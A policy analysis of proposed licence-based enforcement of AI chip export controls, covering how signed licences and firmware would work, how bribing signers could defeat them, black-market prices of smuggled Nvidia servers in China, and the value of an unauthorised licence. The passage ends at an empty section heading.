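# Could a bribe buy an AI chip licence? The value of an unauthorised signature and the price of the people who could give it

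## How chip licences would be signed, and what a signer could sell

AI accelerators, also called GPUs, are chips built for training and running AI models. Examples include Nvidia's H100, H200 and B300. Since 2022 the United States has restricted exports of the most advanced ones to China and other countries of concern, but smugglers have evaded the restrictions on a large scale. *Should We Track AI Chips?* (Tavenner, 2026) cites an estimate that they brought more than 450,000 advanced chips into China in 2024 and 2025.

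A smuggled chip computes as well as a legal one. Some researchers have proposed building or reprogramming AI chips to run at full power only with a digitally signed licence, so that a smuggled chip without one would be nearly worthless. Somebody has to approve each signature, and a buyer of banned chips might pay that person to approve one. Whether a bribe could buy a signature, and whether requiring two people to approve it would prevent the sale, depends first on what the signature would unlock.

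The word "licence" has two meanings here. An export licence is a government's legal permission to ship a controlled product to a given buyer. In the United States, the Bureau of Industry and Security, part of the Commerce Department, handles export licences. *Nvidia To Use Fleet Intelligence Tool To Combat GPU Smuggling* (Martin, 2026) reports that rules the bureau issued in November 2026 require one for advanced chips going to Malaysia, Singapore, Indonesia, Thailand or Brazil. A company that ships without the licence breaks the law, but the chips still run normally. A chip licence is a digitally signed file that a chip would need in order to work, or to work at full power. It takes effect in the hardware, wherever the hardware is. Chip licences would add a new corruption problem to the old one of corrupt officials granting export licences.

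### How a chip tells a genuine file from a forged one

A digital signature rests on two numbers that a computer generates as a pair. The owner keeps one of them secret (the signing key, or private key) and gives out the other (the public key). To sign a file, a program reduces it to a short fingerprint, the hash, and combines the hash with the signing key to produce the signature, which travels with the file. In symbols, with *m* for the file, *sk* for the signing key and *pk* for the public key:

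*s* = Sign(*sk*, *m*), and Verify(*pk*, *m*, *s*) gives true or false.

The check gives "true" only if the signature came from the matching signing key and nobody has altered the file since. Changing one digit of *m* changes the hash, so the check fails. With a sound algorithm and a long enough key, nobody can feasibly compute a valid *s* from the public key alone. The chip therefore needs to store only the public key, and an attacker who takes the chip apart finds nothing that helps to forge a licence. The signing key is kept elsewhere, controlled by an organisation and its staff.

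Petrie (2024), in *Near-Term Enforcement of AI Chip Export Controls Using a Firmware-Based Design*, worked out how accelerators already on the market could enforce licences after a firmware update. Firmware is the low-level software that a chip loads at start-up. The scheme, known as offline licensing, leans on three security features:

- Firmware verification, often called secure boot. Before the chip starts, it checks the manufacturer's signature on the firmware. Firmware that somebody has modified does not load.
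- Rollback protection. A counter that can only go up holds the lowest firmware version the chip will load. Without it, an owner could reinstall genuine, properly signed firmware from before the licensing scheme began.
- Secure memory, which keeps its contents when the power is off and which the owner cannot easily rewrite. It holds the chip's identity number and a record of used licences.

Nvidia's product brief for the H100 lists secure boot and rollback protection. Petrie infers from this that the H100 has everything the scheme strictly needs, although it is unclear how much secure memory is still free.

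The licence itself is a small file with an identity number for the chip, a serial number for the licence and an allowance of clock cycles, the ticks that pace a processor's work. The example in the paper grants 10<sup>15</sup> cycles. At 1.5 to 2 gigahertz that comes to between six and eight days of running. The procedure goes like this:

1. The chip verifies its firmware, starts up and looks in its memory for a licence.
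2. It tests whether the identity number in the file matches its own, whether the serial number is higher than any it has used before, whether the allowance is a sensible figure, and whether the signature fits the regulator's public key.
3. If a test fails, the chip returns an error and computes nothing. If all succeed, it records the serial number, so that the same file cannot serve twice, and adds the allowance to a meter.
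4. The meter counts down as the chip works. At zero the chip halts and looks for the next licence.

In this design, the manufacturer's key signs firmware and the regulator's key signs licences. The chip finds the regulator's public key inside the firmware, where only the manufacturer's signature protects it. The chip would load firmware with a valid manufacturer's signature even if it contained somebody else's public key or left out the licence check. People who can get firmware signed can therefore defeat the licensing scheme, however carefully the regulator guards its own key.

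Petrie accepts that the firmware design is open to physical attacks on the hardware, which would let a buyer do without a signature, but expects these attacks to need expensive equipment and to be hard to repeat reliably on thousands of chips. The cost of such an attack limits the size of a bribe, because a buyer has no reason to pay a signer more than it would cost to break the chips open.

### Moving the check into the circuits

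The design in *Embedded Off-Switches for AI Compute* (Petrie, 2025) would make a physical attack harder by moving the licence check from the firmware into thousands of small circuits, called security blocks, spread across the chip. Each block controls a minor but necessary operation, such as routing data or adding numbers. When the power comes on, each block starts with a usage allowance of zero. It generates a 128-bit random number and sends it, probably through the chip's owner, to whoever authorises use. The authoriser signs a licence for that number alone, and the block checks the signature against a public key that the maker has fixed in the wiring. A block needs fewer than 40,000 transistors, so 10,000 blocks would take up about half a per cent of a chip like the H100. An attacker would have to disable most of the blocks without damaging the circuits beside them.

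In this design, firmware no longer carries the regulator's public key, so a briber could not switch the check off just by getting signed firmware from the chipmaker. Software on the chip only carries random numbers out and licences back, and the design treats everything outside the block as untrusted. A dishonest employee of the chipmaker would have to act much earlier, by planting a flaw in the circuit design. Petrie would counter this by auditing the layout and taking apart a sample of finished chips.

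Licences are also short-lived. The allowance disappears at power-off, and each licence works for only one random number in one block. A buyer who wanted to run smuggled chips for years would need the signer to keep approving new licences, and each approval would bring another risk of discovery.

There would be too many licences for officials to review individually. To work out how likely a random number is to repeat, Petrie assumes a million chips with a thousand blocks each and two licences per block per day, which makes two billion licences a day. A server would sign automatically for every chip on an approved list, and officials would decide which chips go on the list. Much the same is true of a variant of the firmware design in which each chip requests permission at start-up and a pre-authorised chip gets its signature at once. In either case, a corrupt official would be selling an entry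 in a register, and that entry may still be there when an auditor compares the register with shipping records.

New hardware could not help soon, because it takes years to design and manufacture and even longer to displace the chips already in use. A licensing scheme that began in the next few years would have to rely on firmware for most of the chips it covered.

### One licence, or firmware for every chip

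Under the firmware design, a signer could help to release two quite different things.

An unauthorised chip licence works only on the chips it names, and only until its allowance runs out. The buyer has to risk handing over the identity numbers of the smuggled chips, and must come back for more licences. If an inspection finds chips missing from their data centre, the regulator can stop issuing licences for them. How long each licence lasts is a design choice. Petrie notes that the secure memory may have room for only tens or hundreds of further bits, which limits how many licences a chip can record in its lifetime, and suggests larger allowances to get around this. Larger allowances would use less memory, but they would make each licence worth more to a buyer. Owners might also hoard licences, unless the regulator requires proof that they have used their old ones before it issues new ones.

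Limit-removing firmware is validly signed firmware that removes the licence check or a performance cap on every chip that accepts it. It does not have to list the chips it will run on, and it does not expire. Anyone who has the file can copy it, so one release could work on every smuggled chip of the model it was made for, including chips whose owners had no part in the bribe.

The manufacturer also could not easily revoke a corrupted firmware release. The usual remedy for bad firmware is an update that also raises the version counter, after which the chip rejects the old release. But the owner has to install that update, and the owner of a smuggled chip will not. Petrie notes that if a release has an accidental flaw, the owner of a chip last updated before that release can go on exploiting the flaw indefinitely. The same would be true of deliberately corrupted firmware. This difference in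 reach explains why the two kinds of release are worth such different sums, more than anything about the signers does.

A stolen copy of the licence signing key would be worth more than a single licence, because its holder could issue unlimited licences without anyone's approval. Organisations guard against this with a hardware security module, a tamper-resistant device that stores the key and does the signing internally. If the module works as intended, a bribed signer could sell signatures but not the key itself, because staff can use the key but cannot copy it out of the device. Petrie recommends such modules, along with different keys for different batches of chips, so that one theft would not expose every batch.

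### Who would sign, and what a two-person rule asks of them

A signer here is an employee or official whose approval is needed before the signing key is used. For firmware, signers are in practice the chipmaker's engineers and security staff who approve a release. For licences, they would more likely be government officials. Petrie does not name a regulator but argues that chipmakers should probably not decide on licences, because they have a conflict of interest, and should at most distribute files that the regulator has signed. The 2025 design also leaves open who would decide, and mentions domestic regulators or a group of countries under an international agreement.

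A two-person rule, also called dual control or the four-eyes principle, requires two authorised people to approve an action before it can go ahead. The rule works only if each person has credentials the other cannot use, and each examines the request instead of trusting that the colleague has done so. It can be enforced through an office procedure, which an administrator may be able to override. The security module can also require both people's credentials before it signs. Or the chip can require signatures from two different keys, so that no single organisation can produce a valid file.

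The published designs come closest to the last of these. Petrie suggests that several regulators, or a fraction of them such as two-thirds, might have to sign each licence, and the 2025 paper proposes a quorum of independent parties. Neither proposal addresses how many individuals inside each institution would have to agree.

How well such a rule resists bribery depends partly on how many pairs of people could sign and which key the rule covers. If any two of ten authorised colleagues can approve a licence, a buyer has 45 possible pairs to bribe. If one approval must come from five people at the chipmaker and the other from five officials, there are 25 pairs, and the two members of a pair may never have met. Petrie suggests multiple signatures for licences, but the 2024 paper's only requirement for the firmware key is that the manufacturer keep it secure. Under that design, even a requirement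 for three governments to sign every licence would be a few lines of firmware code, which anyone able to get new firmware signed could delete.

Even a well-enforced two-person rule only helps if both people understand what they are approving. Petrie mentions that an attacker could get an employee of the chipmaker to introduce a backdoor, a hidden way round the check. That employee need not be a signer, and two honest signers could approve the release without noticing. A smuggler could also deceive honest licensing officials with a false application. A second reviewer is probably more useful in that case, because an official can compare a list of chips with sales and inspection records fairly easily, while even a specialist would find it hard to spot a few malicious lines in a large firmware release.

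### What exists in December 2026

No government enforces an export licence through a key on the chip. *Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development* (O'Gara, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) treats offline licensing as something governments and AI developers may adopt in future, and distinguishes it from location verification, which reports where a chip is. The H100 already has part of what offline licensing would need, because it authenticates its firmware before running it. Some people therefore already control firmware signing, but there is no licence check for them to remove.

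The Chip Security Act, a bill on chip location that members of Congress introduced in May 2025, cleared the House Foreign Affairs Committee in March 2026. Rehman (2026), in *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act*, quotes the committee's text. Within a year of enactment, the Commerce Secretary would have to require a "chip security mechanism" on covered chips that go abroad, to allow reliable verification of whether they have been illegally diverted. The mechanism could be software, firmware, hardware or a physical measure such as periodic on-site audits. Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Rep. Foster Chip-Tracking Mandates Were Feasible, Report Says* (2026), summarising a report in *MIT Technology Review*, says that inspections, company statements or location signals from the chip could each satisfy the requirement. All of these detect diversion, but the bill does not require a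 diverted chip to stop working.

The industry has sent mixed signals about whether even this is practical. The Semiconductor Industry Association, which includes Nvidia, called the tracking requirements "new, untested, and potentially infeasible" in March 2026. Bill Foster, a Democratic representative who cosponsors the bill, said Nvidia's people had told him in technical discussions, but never in writing, that they could do it.

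By July, lawmakers were moving to put the bill and two other measures on China and chips into the annual defence bill (Chow, 2026, *Beijing denounces US chip curbs as threat to global supply chains*). On 3 December Tim Scott, who chairs the Senate Banking Committee, backed the chip measures for the first time, according to a Politico report quoted in *Tim Scott Endorses Chip Measures for Defense Bill* (Political Wire, 2026). *US Congress Moves to Ban Blackwell Chip Sales to China* (Faisal, 2026) describes Scott as the last lawmaker whose approval the three bills needed to join the package. Negotiators expected to release the text within days. Congress has passed a defence bill every year for more than half a century, so the Act's prospects look good, but it was not yet law at the start of December.

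Nvidia has partly moved ahead of it. On 30 November 2026 the company announced that it would require "neoclouds" outside the United States, newer cloud providers that mostly rent out AI computing, to use its Fleet Intelligence software. Customers use the software to verify the identity and location of their chips for government audits, and Nvidia will also keep inspecting customers' sites in person after delivery. The software estimates location from data that the servers report and from delays in communication, according to EconoTimes' *Nvidia Requires Emerging Overseas Cloud Providers to Track GPU Locations* (2026). No signal travels faster than light, so a reply that comes back within a thousandth of a second cannot have come from more than 150 kilometres away. Fleet Intelligence covers a little over 100,000 data-centre GPUs so far, less than a quarter of the number that smugglers are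 thought to have taken into China in two years.

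## What smuggled Nvidia accelerators sell for in China

Nobody has yet sold a chip licence on the black market, so the nearest substitute for a price is the markup Chinese buyers already pay for hardware that US rules bar them from buying. The markup is the price of a smuggled chip or server in China minus its ordinary US price. Traders usually sell the newest accelerators as complete eight-chip servers, so the markup per chip is an eighth of the markup per server.

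Smuggled Nvidia accelerators sold for between $10,000 and $20,000 a chip in China in the second half of 2025. By late November 2026, vendors in Shenzhen were asking more than $300,000 a chip.

### Prices from July 2025 to November 2026

Smuggled chips were once plentiful enough to make computing cheap in China. In 2024 the *Financial Times* found that data-centre computing time on banned Nvidia chips cost less there than in the United States, as GZERO Media's *When banned US chips are cheaper in China* recounts. By the following summer, buyers of the chips themselves were paying a premium.

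In July 2025 the same newspaper looked into sales of the B200, then the most sought-after model. *Nvidia's flagship chips pour into China via gray channels* (Lee and Li) relays its findings. Vendors had been promoting the chips on TikTok and RedNote since May and offering testing and after-sales support. An eight-chip server cost 3 to 3.5 million yuan ($420,000 to $490,000), about 50% above the standard price. That implies a standard price of roughly $280,000 to $330,000 and a markup of roughly $17,500 to $20,000 a chip.

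The B300 began shipping in September 2025. *Prices of Nvidia's B300 server at $1 million in China* (Pan, Mo and Chen, Reuters, April 2026) cites four anonymous industry sources who said that the price of a B300 server in China had risen from about 4 million yuan in late 2025 to about 7 million, or $1 million. Two of them put the American price at $550,000, up from around $500,000. At the article's exchange rate, 4 million yuan is about $590,000, so the markup rose from about $11,000 a chip in late 2025 to $56,000 by April.

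In June several chip traders told the *Financial Times* that prices had risen again. The DGX B300, Nvidia's own version of the eight-chip server, was selling for more than 8 million yuan. Thubron, in *Nvidia's banned AI servers are selling for $1.1 million*, converts this to about $1.1 million and gives the American price as around $400,000. Prices of older and smaller products had also risen, according to Tom's Hardware's *China black market Nvidia prices rocket in wake of smuggling crackdown*. Servers built on the A100, a chip from 2020, went from about 200,000 yuan in late 2025 to as much as 600,000, and the RTX 6000 Pro, a workstation card, from roughly 50,000 yuan at the start of the year to as much as 130,000.

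The steepest rise came in the autumn. On 9 November, *Nvidia cracks down on overseas cloud AI GPU rentals for China* (Downing, 2026) put the black-market price of a B300 "rack" at $2.8 million. A rack is strictly a cabinet that can hold several servers, but Lee and Li use the word for a single eight-chip machine, and Downing probably does too, because the figure fits between the earlier and later server prices. Later that month a *Washington Post* reporter visited Huaqiangbei, the electronics market in Shenzhen, where vendors wanted $3 million to $3.4 million for an eight-chip server that had cost $2 million two months earlier (summarised in *Banned Nvidia Chips Are Still on Sale in Shenzhen*, Shalev, 2026). Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution, an American think tank, told the newspaper that the same server sells for $500,000 to $600,000 in the United States.

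| When | Server (eight chips) | Price in China | US price | Markup per chip | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| July 2025 | B200 | $420,000–490,000 | $280,000–330,000 (implied) | $17,500–20,000 | *Financial Times*, in Lee and Li |
| Late 2025 | B300 | about $590,000 | about $500,000 | about $11,000 | Pan and colleagues |
| April 2026 | B300 | about $1 million | about $550,000 | about $56,000 | Pan and colleagues |
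| June 2026 | DGX B300 | over $1.1 million | about $400,000 | about $88,000 | *Financial Times*, in Thubron |
| September 2026 | B300 | about $2 million | $500,000–600,000 | $175,000–188,000 | *Washington Post*, in Shalev |
| Early November 2026 | B300 | $2.8 million | $550,000 (assumed) | about $281,000 | Downing |
| Late November 2026 | B300 | $3–3.4 million | $500,000–600,000 | $300,000–363,000 | *Washington Post*, in Shalev |

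Two deals give a partial check on the table's early rows. *Diversion and resale* (2026), a study by the research group Epoch AI of how much computing power smugglers have taken into China, lists cases from 2024 and 2025, with resale values where sources gave them. A trader called Leslie Zhou sold about 2,000 chips, ordinarily worth about $50 million, for $103 million. A broker known as Mike sold 4,800 chips, ordinarily worth $180 million, for $230 million. The markups were about $26,500 and $10,400 a chip, close to the table's figures for 2025. Epoch AI suggests, as a rough guide, that resale prices could be 1.5 to 2 times the manufacturer's price, and every quote since June 2026 has reached or passed the top of that range.

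### How much the American price matters

With *P*<sub>CN</sub> for the price of a server in China and *P*<sub>US</sub> for its price in the United States, the markup per chip is

*m* = (*P*<sub>CN</sub> − *P*<sub>US</sub>) / 8.

Reports from 2026 put *P*<sub>US</sub> between $400,000 and $600,000. The prices may differ partly because server configurations vary, since the price also covers processors, memory and networking equipment, and partly because memory became more expensive during the year. Using $400,000 instead of $550,000 adds $18,750 to the markup on each chip, regardless of the price in China.

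The difference between the two American prices, $18,750 a chip, was large in April. The markup was $56,000 a chip with the Reuters figures, but would be $75,000, a third more, with the lower American price. In June it was $88,000 a chip with the $400,000 that the *Financial Times* used, and $69,000 with the American price from Reuters. So about three-fifths of the apparent rise in the markup between April and June comes from the different American prices in the two reports. By late November the $18,750 was only 5 or 6% of the markup, and almost all the uncertainty was about the Chinese price.

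Exchange rates add a smaller error. At the rate in the Reuters article, 8 million yuan is $1.17 million, not $1.1 million, which would raise June's markup by another $9,000 a chip.

The multiples in headlines also depend on which prices are compared. *Export-banned Nvidia Blackwell B300 servers are openly for sale in China* (Ferreira, 2026) puts the November quotes at five to six times the American price. *在深圳華強北市場 報價比美國高五倍* (星島日報, 2026), from the Chinese-language newspaper Sing Tao Daily, puts them at five to seven times. Both ranges fit the same quotes, since $3 million is five times $600,000 and $3.4 million is nearly seven times $500,000.

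### Why prices rose

American enforcement caused much of the rise in prices. Washington tightened its controls on smuggling at the end of 2025. On 19 March 2026 US authorities arrested Yih-Shyan Liaw, a co-founder of the server maker Supermicro, over an alleged scheme to divert about $2.5 billion worth of servers to Chinese buyers. Liaw has pleaded not guilty. The Next Web's *Nvidia B300 servers sell for $1 million in China* (2026) treats the arrest as the turning point, because it showed brokers and shippers that the risk had grown. Taiwan and Malaysia then opened investigations, which closed routes that traders had relied on. Reuters's sources also blamed the crackdown, but they said prices had been climbing since early in the year. The arrest therefore probably sped up a rise already under way.

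The Chinese government blocked the legal alternative. The Trump administration had approved exports of the H200, an older and weaker chip than the B300, but Chinese customs officers received instructions to stop it at the border. Months after the approval, US Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick confirmed that Nvidia had sold no H200s to Chinese companies. Beijing wanted firms to buy from domestic suppliers such as Huawei, whose Ascend 950PR came out in March. Huawei could not make enough of them, and its software lagged well behind Nvidia's, so many buyers went to the black market. The freeze has since eased a little. Fadilpasic (2026) reported in September, in *Nvidia Finally Breaks Back Into The Chinese Market, But There's A Catch*, that Nvidia had sent some AI chips to China on tightly controlled terms. Black-market prices rose by half or more in the following two months, so these shipments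 cannot have done much to relieve the shortage.

Meanwhile Chinese AI firms needed far more computing power to serve their customers. MiniMax, Zhipu and Alibaba's Qwen each reported that use of their models in February and March was up to six or seven times its December level, according to Morgan Stanley figures that Pan and colleagues quote. Many large companies did not want to own Nvidia hardware for fear of US sanctions, and some smaller ones could no longer afford it. They rented instead, and the price of a B300 server rose as high as 190,000 yuan (about $28,000) a month on a one-year contract. Rents in China had been lower than American ones in 2024, but by June they matched or exceeded them.

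Chinese firms' one other source of computing power was renting chips in data centres abroad. That option also began to close in November 2026. Nvidia told its cloud partners to sell at least 51% of their services to non-Chinese companies under new contracts, according to a *Financial Times* report described in *Nvidia tells cloud partners to cap Chinese business at 49%, FT reports* (Stan, 2026). Sales staff passed on the instruction by word of mouth. On 16 November the Bureau of Industry and Security announced a rule restricting Chinese firms' remote access to AI chips, and it took effect three days later.

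The effect outside China was the opposite. *US moves to 'close off indirect access' as Nvidia B300s hit resale* (Stan, 2026) relays a CNBC report that sellers had begun offering thousands of B300s meant for data centres that rent computing power to Chinese companies. Jack Duhamel, president of the marketplace GPU Mart, said the surge came directly from the new rule. Rental prices elsewhere in Asia dipped, while stallholders in Shenzhen were asking for $3 million and more. A worldwide shortage would have pushed up prices on both sides of the border, so the shortage was of B300s already inside China.

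The rule accounts for only part of the autumn rise, since the price had reached $2.8 million a week before the announcement. Some of the servers now on offer in Asia may reach China, which would probably lower the price there.

### How many chips smugglers have brought in

A markup shows how much a buyer would pay for one more server, but the value of limit-removing firmware would depend on how many chips are already in China. Epoch AI published the most detailed estimate of smuggling in April 2026. Its median estimate is 660,000 H100-equivalents through the end of 2025, with a 90% confidence interval of 290,000 to 1.6 million. An H100-equivalent is the computing power of one Nvidia H100, so a newer chip counts for more than an older one.

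Epoch AI arrived at this by two methods. One follows the chips out of the legitimate supply chain:

1. List every alleged diversion in indictments and press investigations from 2024 and 2025. Together these cases cover about 157,000 chips, or 282,000 H100-equivalents.
2. Reduce the total, because some allegations may be false or exaggerated and some chips may never have reached China.
3. Scale the result up for smuggling that nobody has detected. Epoch AI's central assumption is that about a quarter comes to light, a guess it bases partly on detection rates for tax evasion and corporate fraud.

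This gives a median of about 530,000, with a 90% interval from 180,000 to 1.6 million.

The other method starts from the sellers in China. Reporters for the *Wall Street Journal* counted more than 70 distributors online in 2024, and the *New York Times* found nearly 100 stores that claimed to have banned chips. Epoch AI multiplies a range for the number of vendors by a range for each vendor's yearly sales, from about 200 to 12,000 chips. It allows for larger operations in the months of 2025 when the United States blocked the H20, a weaker chip that Nvidia had designed for China. It then adds an estimate for chips that buyers smuggle in without a dealer. The median is about 700,000 chips, with an interval of 230,000 to 2.3 million.

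The final estimate combines the two methods, with more weight on the diversion cases. The methods agree fairly well, but this is less reassuring than it seems because a few cases feed into both. Two unproven cases, Supermicro and a Singaporean cloud provider called Megaspeed, also make up almost nine-tenths of the alleged computing power on the diversion side. Megaspeed imported at least 136,000 Nvidia GPUs, and Nvidia's inspections accounted for about 86,000 at Megaspeed's sites. The Megaspeed figure comes from the missing 50,000, which may or may not be in China. Epoch AI's model allows for the possibility that none of them are.

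Earlier estimates are lower but overlap with this one. Erich Grunewald and Tim Fist of the Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank, estimated that 140,000 chips were smuggled in 2024 alone, with a range of 20,000 to 800,000. Aqib Zakaria of the newsletter ChinaTalk extended their work through 2025 and reached 452,000 H100-equivalents. The gap in the number of chips is small, with Zakaria estimating 378,000 and Epoch AI 466,000. The figure Tavenner cites, more than 450,000 chips, falls between the two. Epoch AI's total in H100-equivalents is higher mainly because it assumes that smugglers carried more of the newest models. The three estimates are not independent, because Zakaria built on Grunewald and Fist's work and Epoch AI modelled the Chinese market in much the same way as they did.

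Nvidia called smuggling "a drop in the bucket" after B300s turned up in the network of the state-owned China Telecom, according to Tom's Hardware's *Illegal Nvidia Blackwell Ultra B300 GPUs found inside state-owned China Telecom's network*. That is defensible globally, since Epoch AI's median estimate is that smuggled chips make up about 3% of the world's AI computing power, but the same chips would be roughly a third of the computing power in China.

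### What a markup can show

The price of a smuggled server has to cover the American price, the smugglers' costs, and the risk of seizure or prison. Anything left over is a scarcity premium, which exists because buyers want more servers than smugglers can deliver. Only this premium is profit that somebody might share with a bribed official. A buyer with an unauthorised licence would still need to smuggle in the chips and pay the people who carried them.

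In late 2025 smugglers were willing to trade at a markup of around $11,000 a chip, so their costs and payment for risk cannot have been much more than that at the time. Both have surely grown since the arrests, though nobody outside the trade knows by how much. The price of A100 servers tripled, even though most of those on sale in 2026 had probably been in China for years and did not need to be smuggled in again. The crackdown also added little to local dealers' risk, because selling restricted chips is not illegal within China. This suggests that scarcity accounts for a large part of the price increase.

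The evidence for these prices is thin. The April prices come from four anonymous people, the June prices from several traders, and the late November prices from stallholders talking to a foreign journalist. The November prices are asking prices, and none of the sources is a record of a completed sale. Sellers have reason to quote a stranger a high price, and Sing Tao Daily reports that merchants in the market expected such prices to put buyers off. The November quotes also look high compared with spring rents. At April's rent, a server bought for 7 million yuan would earn back its price in about three years, and one bought for $3 million in about nine, before electricity and other running costs. Either rents have risen steeply since the spring, or few people are paying $3 million.

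Even an accurate quote for one more server would not hold for a large quantity. Epoch AI's central estimate for 2025 is 280,000 smuggled chips, or 35,000 eight-chip servers. At $3 million each, those servers would cost more than $100 billion. Chinese buyers are unlikely to have bought them all at that price, so multiplying November's markup by the number of smuggled chips would give an unrealistic total. The spring figure of $56,000 a chip has somewhat better support, because the *Financial Times* found a similar price in China two months later from its own interviews.

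In one respect, the markup may understate what an unauthorised signature would be worth. It comes from a market where a smuggled B300 works as well as a legal one, apart from the lack of repairs and support from Nvidia. If chips needed a licence to run, a smuggled server without one would sell for little more than its parts. A buyer might then pay nearly the full value of a working server for the signature, including the ordinary price that now goes to Nvidia and its partners.

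## What an unauthorised licence or firmware release would be worth

A buyer would pay no more for a signature than it is worth to them. This upper limit, the prize *V*, depends on how many chips the signature unlocks, how long they stay unlocked, and how else the buyer could get computing power.

The quickest way to estimate the value of an unauthorised licence or release is to multiply the markup by the number of chips. For 10,000 B300s, which fill 1,250 eight-chip servers, April's markup of $56,000 a chip gives $560 million. Late November's less reliable asking prices would give at least $3 billion.

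### A permanent licence for 10,000 chips

Under a licensing scheme the markup is the wrong starting point, because the signature would supply nearly all of a smuggled chip's value. Let *N* be the number of chips, *W* the value of one working chip in China, and *c* the cost of getting one locked chip there. A permanent licence is then worth

*V* = *N* × (*W* − *c*).

In April a working B300 sold for about $125,000 in China, an eighth of the price of a server. The American price was about $69,000 a chip, and smugglers in late 2025 charged at most $11,000 a chip, so *c* was about $80,000. Subtracting *c* from the Chinese price leaves $45,000 a chip, or $450 million for 10,000 chips. This is less than the markup alone would give, because the buyer still has to pay the smugglers.

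A buyer who already holds locked chips would pay far more. A Chinese company might be in this position if the regulator discovered that its chips had been diverted and stopped renewing their licences. The company cannot recover the $80,000 it spent on each chip, so a licence would be worth the difference between the value of a working chip and the value of its parts. A permanent licence could then be worth up to $125,000 a chip, or $1.25 billion for 10,000 chips. The same would apply to a trader who bought locked chips cheaply, for instance from thieves. Licensing would therefore lower the price of smuggled hardware and raise the value of a signature that unlocks it.

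### What an hour of computing costs

A temporary licence gives its buyer computing time, which has a rental price. At an illustrative $3 per chip-hour, 10,000 chips running continuously for 30 days would provide computing worth $21.6 million. That is about 4% of the $560 million from the markup.

Current rents for the B300 are above $3. EconoTimes' *B200 Implied GPU Rental Price Rises 4.7% as B300 Falls 5.7%* (2026) gives an "implied" market price of $10.85 per chip-hour on 28 November. The cheapest B300 offer on the comparison site behind GPUTable's *Live Cloud GPU Prices* was $3.51 in early September, but such an offer may be for a few chips that the provider can take back at short notice.

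Price indexes disagree even about the same chip. InternetUA's *Бульбашка ШІ тримається упевнено* (2026), a Ukrainian version of a TechCrunch report, lists the B200 in early December at $8.92 an hour from the data firm Ornn and $6.62 from the research firm SemiAnalysis. EconoTimes' *H100 Rental Measures Diverge, With Transactions at $2.74 an Hour* (2026) reports a similar gap in October between completed H100 rentals, at $2.74, and advertised rates, at a median of $3.53. Any estimate based on rents is therefore likely to be off by a third in either direction.

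The sources also disagree on whether rents are still rising. 张 (2026), in *英伟达GPU租赁价格上涨，摩尔、寒武纪、壁仞等国产算力股走强*, reports that Nvidia told investors in mid-November that B300 rents had risen more than 60% since the chip's launch. SemiAnalysis then found that contract rents for the B300 and the related GB300 fell 10% during November, according to 金融界's *SemiAnalysis称英伟达B300、GB300租赁合同价11月环比降10%，马斯克称算力市场已分为两个定价体系* (2026). Elon Musk replied that the average combined two separate markets, with rents falling for clusters of fewer than about 5,000 chips with slower networks but still rising steeply for large, fast ones. Musk's company SpaceX rents out computing power and was looking for more to rent, so Musk knows the market but is not neutral. If Musk is right, the indexes understate the hourly value of 10,000 well-connected chips and overstate that of 10,000 chips scattered among small owners.

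In China, the highest rent reported in April was 190,000 yuan a month for a B300 server, or about $4.86 per chip-hour with eight chips to a server. Rents have risen since. 中财网's *AI算力持续短缺 算力租赁行业量价齐升* (2026) reports that the monthly rent of an H100 server around Beijing and Tianjin rose from 65,000 yuan in June to 96,000 in November, or from about $1.65 to $2.45 per chip-hour. If B300 rents have risen by the same proportion since April, they are now about $7.20 per chip-hour.

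| Rent used for a B300 | Per chip-hour | One chip for a week | 10,000 chips for 30 days |
|---|---|---|---|
| Illustrative rate | $3.00 | $504 | $21.6 million |
| Cheapest listing, September (GPUTable) | $3.51 | $590 | $25.3 million |
| China, April (one-year contract) | $4.86 | $816 | $35.0 million |
| China, November (estimated) | $7.20 | $1,210 | $51.8 million |
| Implied market price, 28 November (EconoTimes) | $10.85 | $1,823 | $78.1 million |

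These figures are somewhat too high as estimates of *V*, because rent also pays for electricity, cooling and staff, which the buyer of a licence would still have to provide. Electricity is a small part of the rent, about 20 cents an hour per chip if each chip and its share of the cooling draw two kilowatts at ten cents a kilowatt-hour.

Rents also give a second estimate of *W*, the value of a chip that works permanently. Suppose that the chip has four useful years left and that the buyer discounts future income by 20% a year, since chips age and rents may fall. With *r* for the hourly rent and 8,760 hours in a year,

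*W* = 8,760 × *r* × (1 − 1.2<sup>−4</sup>) / 0.2 ≈ 22,700 × *r*.

At April's rent in China, a chip is worth about $110,000, close to the $125,000 it then cost there. It is worth $163,000 at the estimated November rent and $246,000 at $10.85 an hour. The stallholders in Shenzhen were asking for the equivalent of $375,000 to $425,000 a chip, more than a chip is worth at any of these rents. A permanent licence is worth about $30,000 a chip at April's rent, and $83,000 at November's, to a buyer who still has to obtain the chips at $80,000 each.

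### How expiry, quotas and revocation shrink the prize

The example licence in Petrie's firmware design lasts about a week. At $7.20 an hour, a week's computing on one chip is worth $1,210, less than 1% of the value of the same chip permanently unlocked. A week's licences for 10,000 chips are worth $12.1 million.

The buyer would want renewals. If the regulator has a probability *p* each week of finding out and stopping the licences, the buyer can expect 1/*p* weekly licences per chip. For 10,000 chips, that is ten weeks of computing worth $121 million if *p* is 10%, or 50 weeks worth $605 million if *p* is 2%.

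This matters even more to a buyer who has not yet bought any chips. At $1,210 a week, a chip that cost $80,000 to buy and smuggle takes 66 weeks to pay for itself. If the regulator has more than about a 1.5% chance of discovering the fraud each week, the buyer should expect to lose money even if the signature is free. Short licences and modest auditing could therefore remove most of the reason to smuggle new chips. Owners of chips that are already locked would still be tempted to buy a signature, since they have already paid for the chips.

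An offline chip cannot receive notice that a licence has been revoked, so it will accept any licence its owner has saved until that licence expires. If an official approved a year's worth of weekly licences for 10,000 chips at once, the buyer would receive up to $629 million of computing, even if the regulator later discovered the bribe. Short licences therefore give little protection unless the regulator also limits how many unused ones an owner can hold, for instance through the proof of use that Petrie suggests.

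Limited memory on the chip, however, could require longer licences, which would be worth more. If a chip had room to record only ten licences over a five-year life, each would have to last six months. A six-month licence would be worth about $31,500 per chip, or $315 million for 10,000 chips. Petrie's alternative, in which the chip requires a new signature each time it starts, needs no such record and would allow much shorter licences.

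If a licence is bound to listed chips, the buyer cannot resell it or use it for replacements when chips fail. A quota on approvals could also reduce the number of chips listed. If officials could add no more than 500 chips to the register before somebody compared it with the manufacturer's sales records, a 30-day licence would be worth $2.6 million at the November rent. A buyer with 10,000 chips would need 20 such approvals, and any one of them could expose the others.

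### The value of limit-removing firmware

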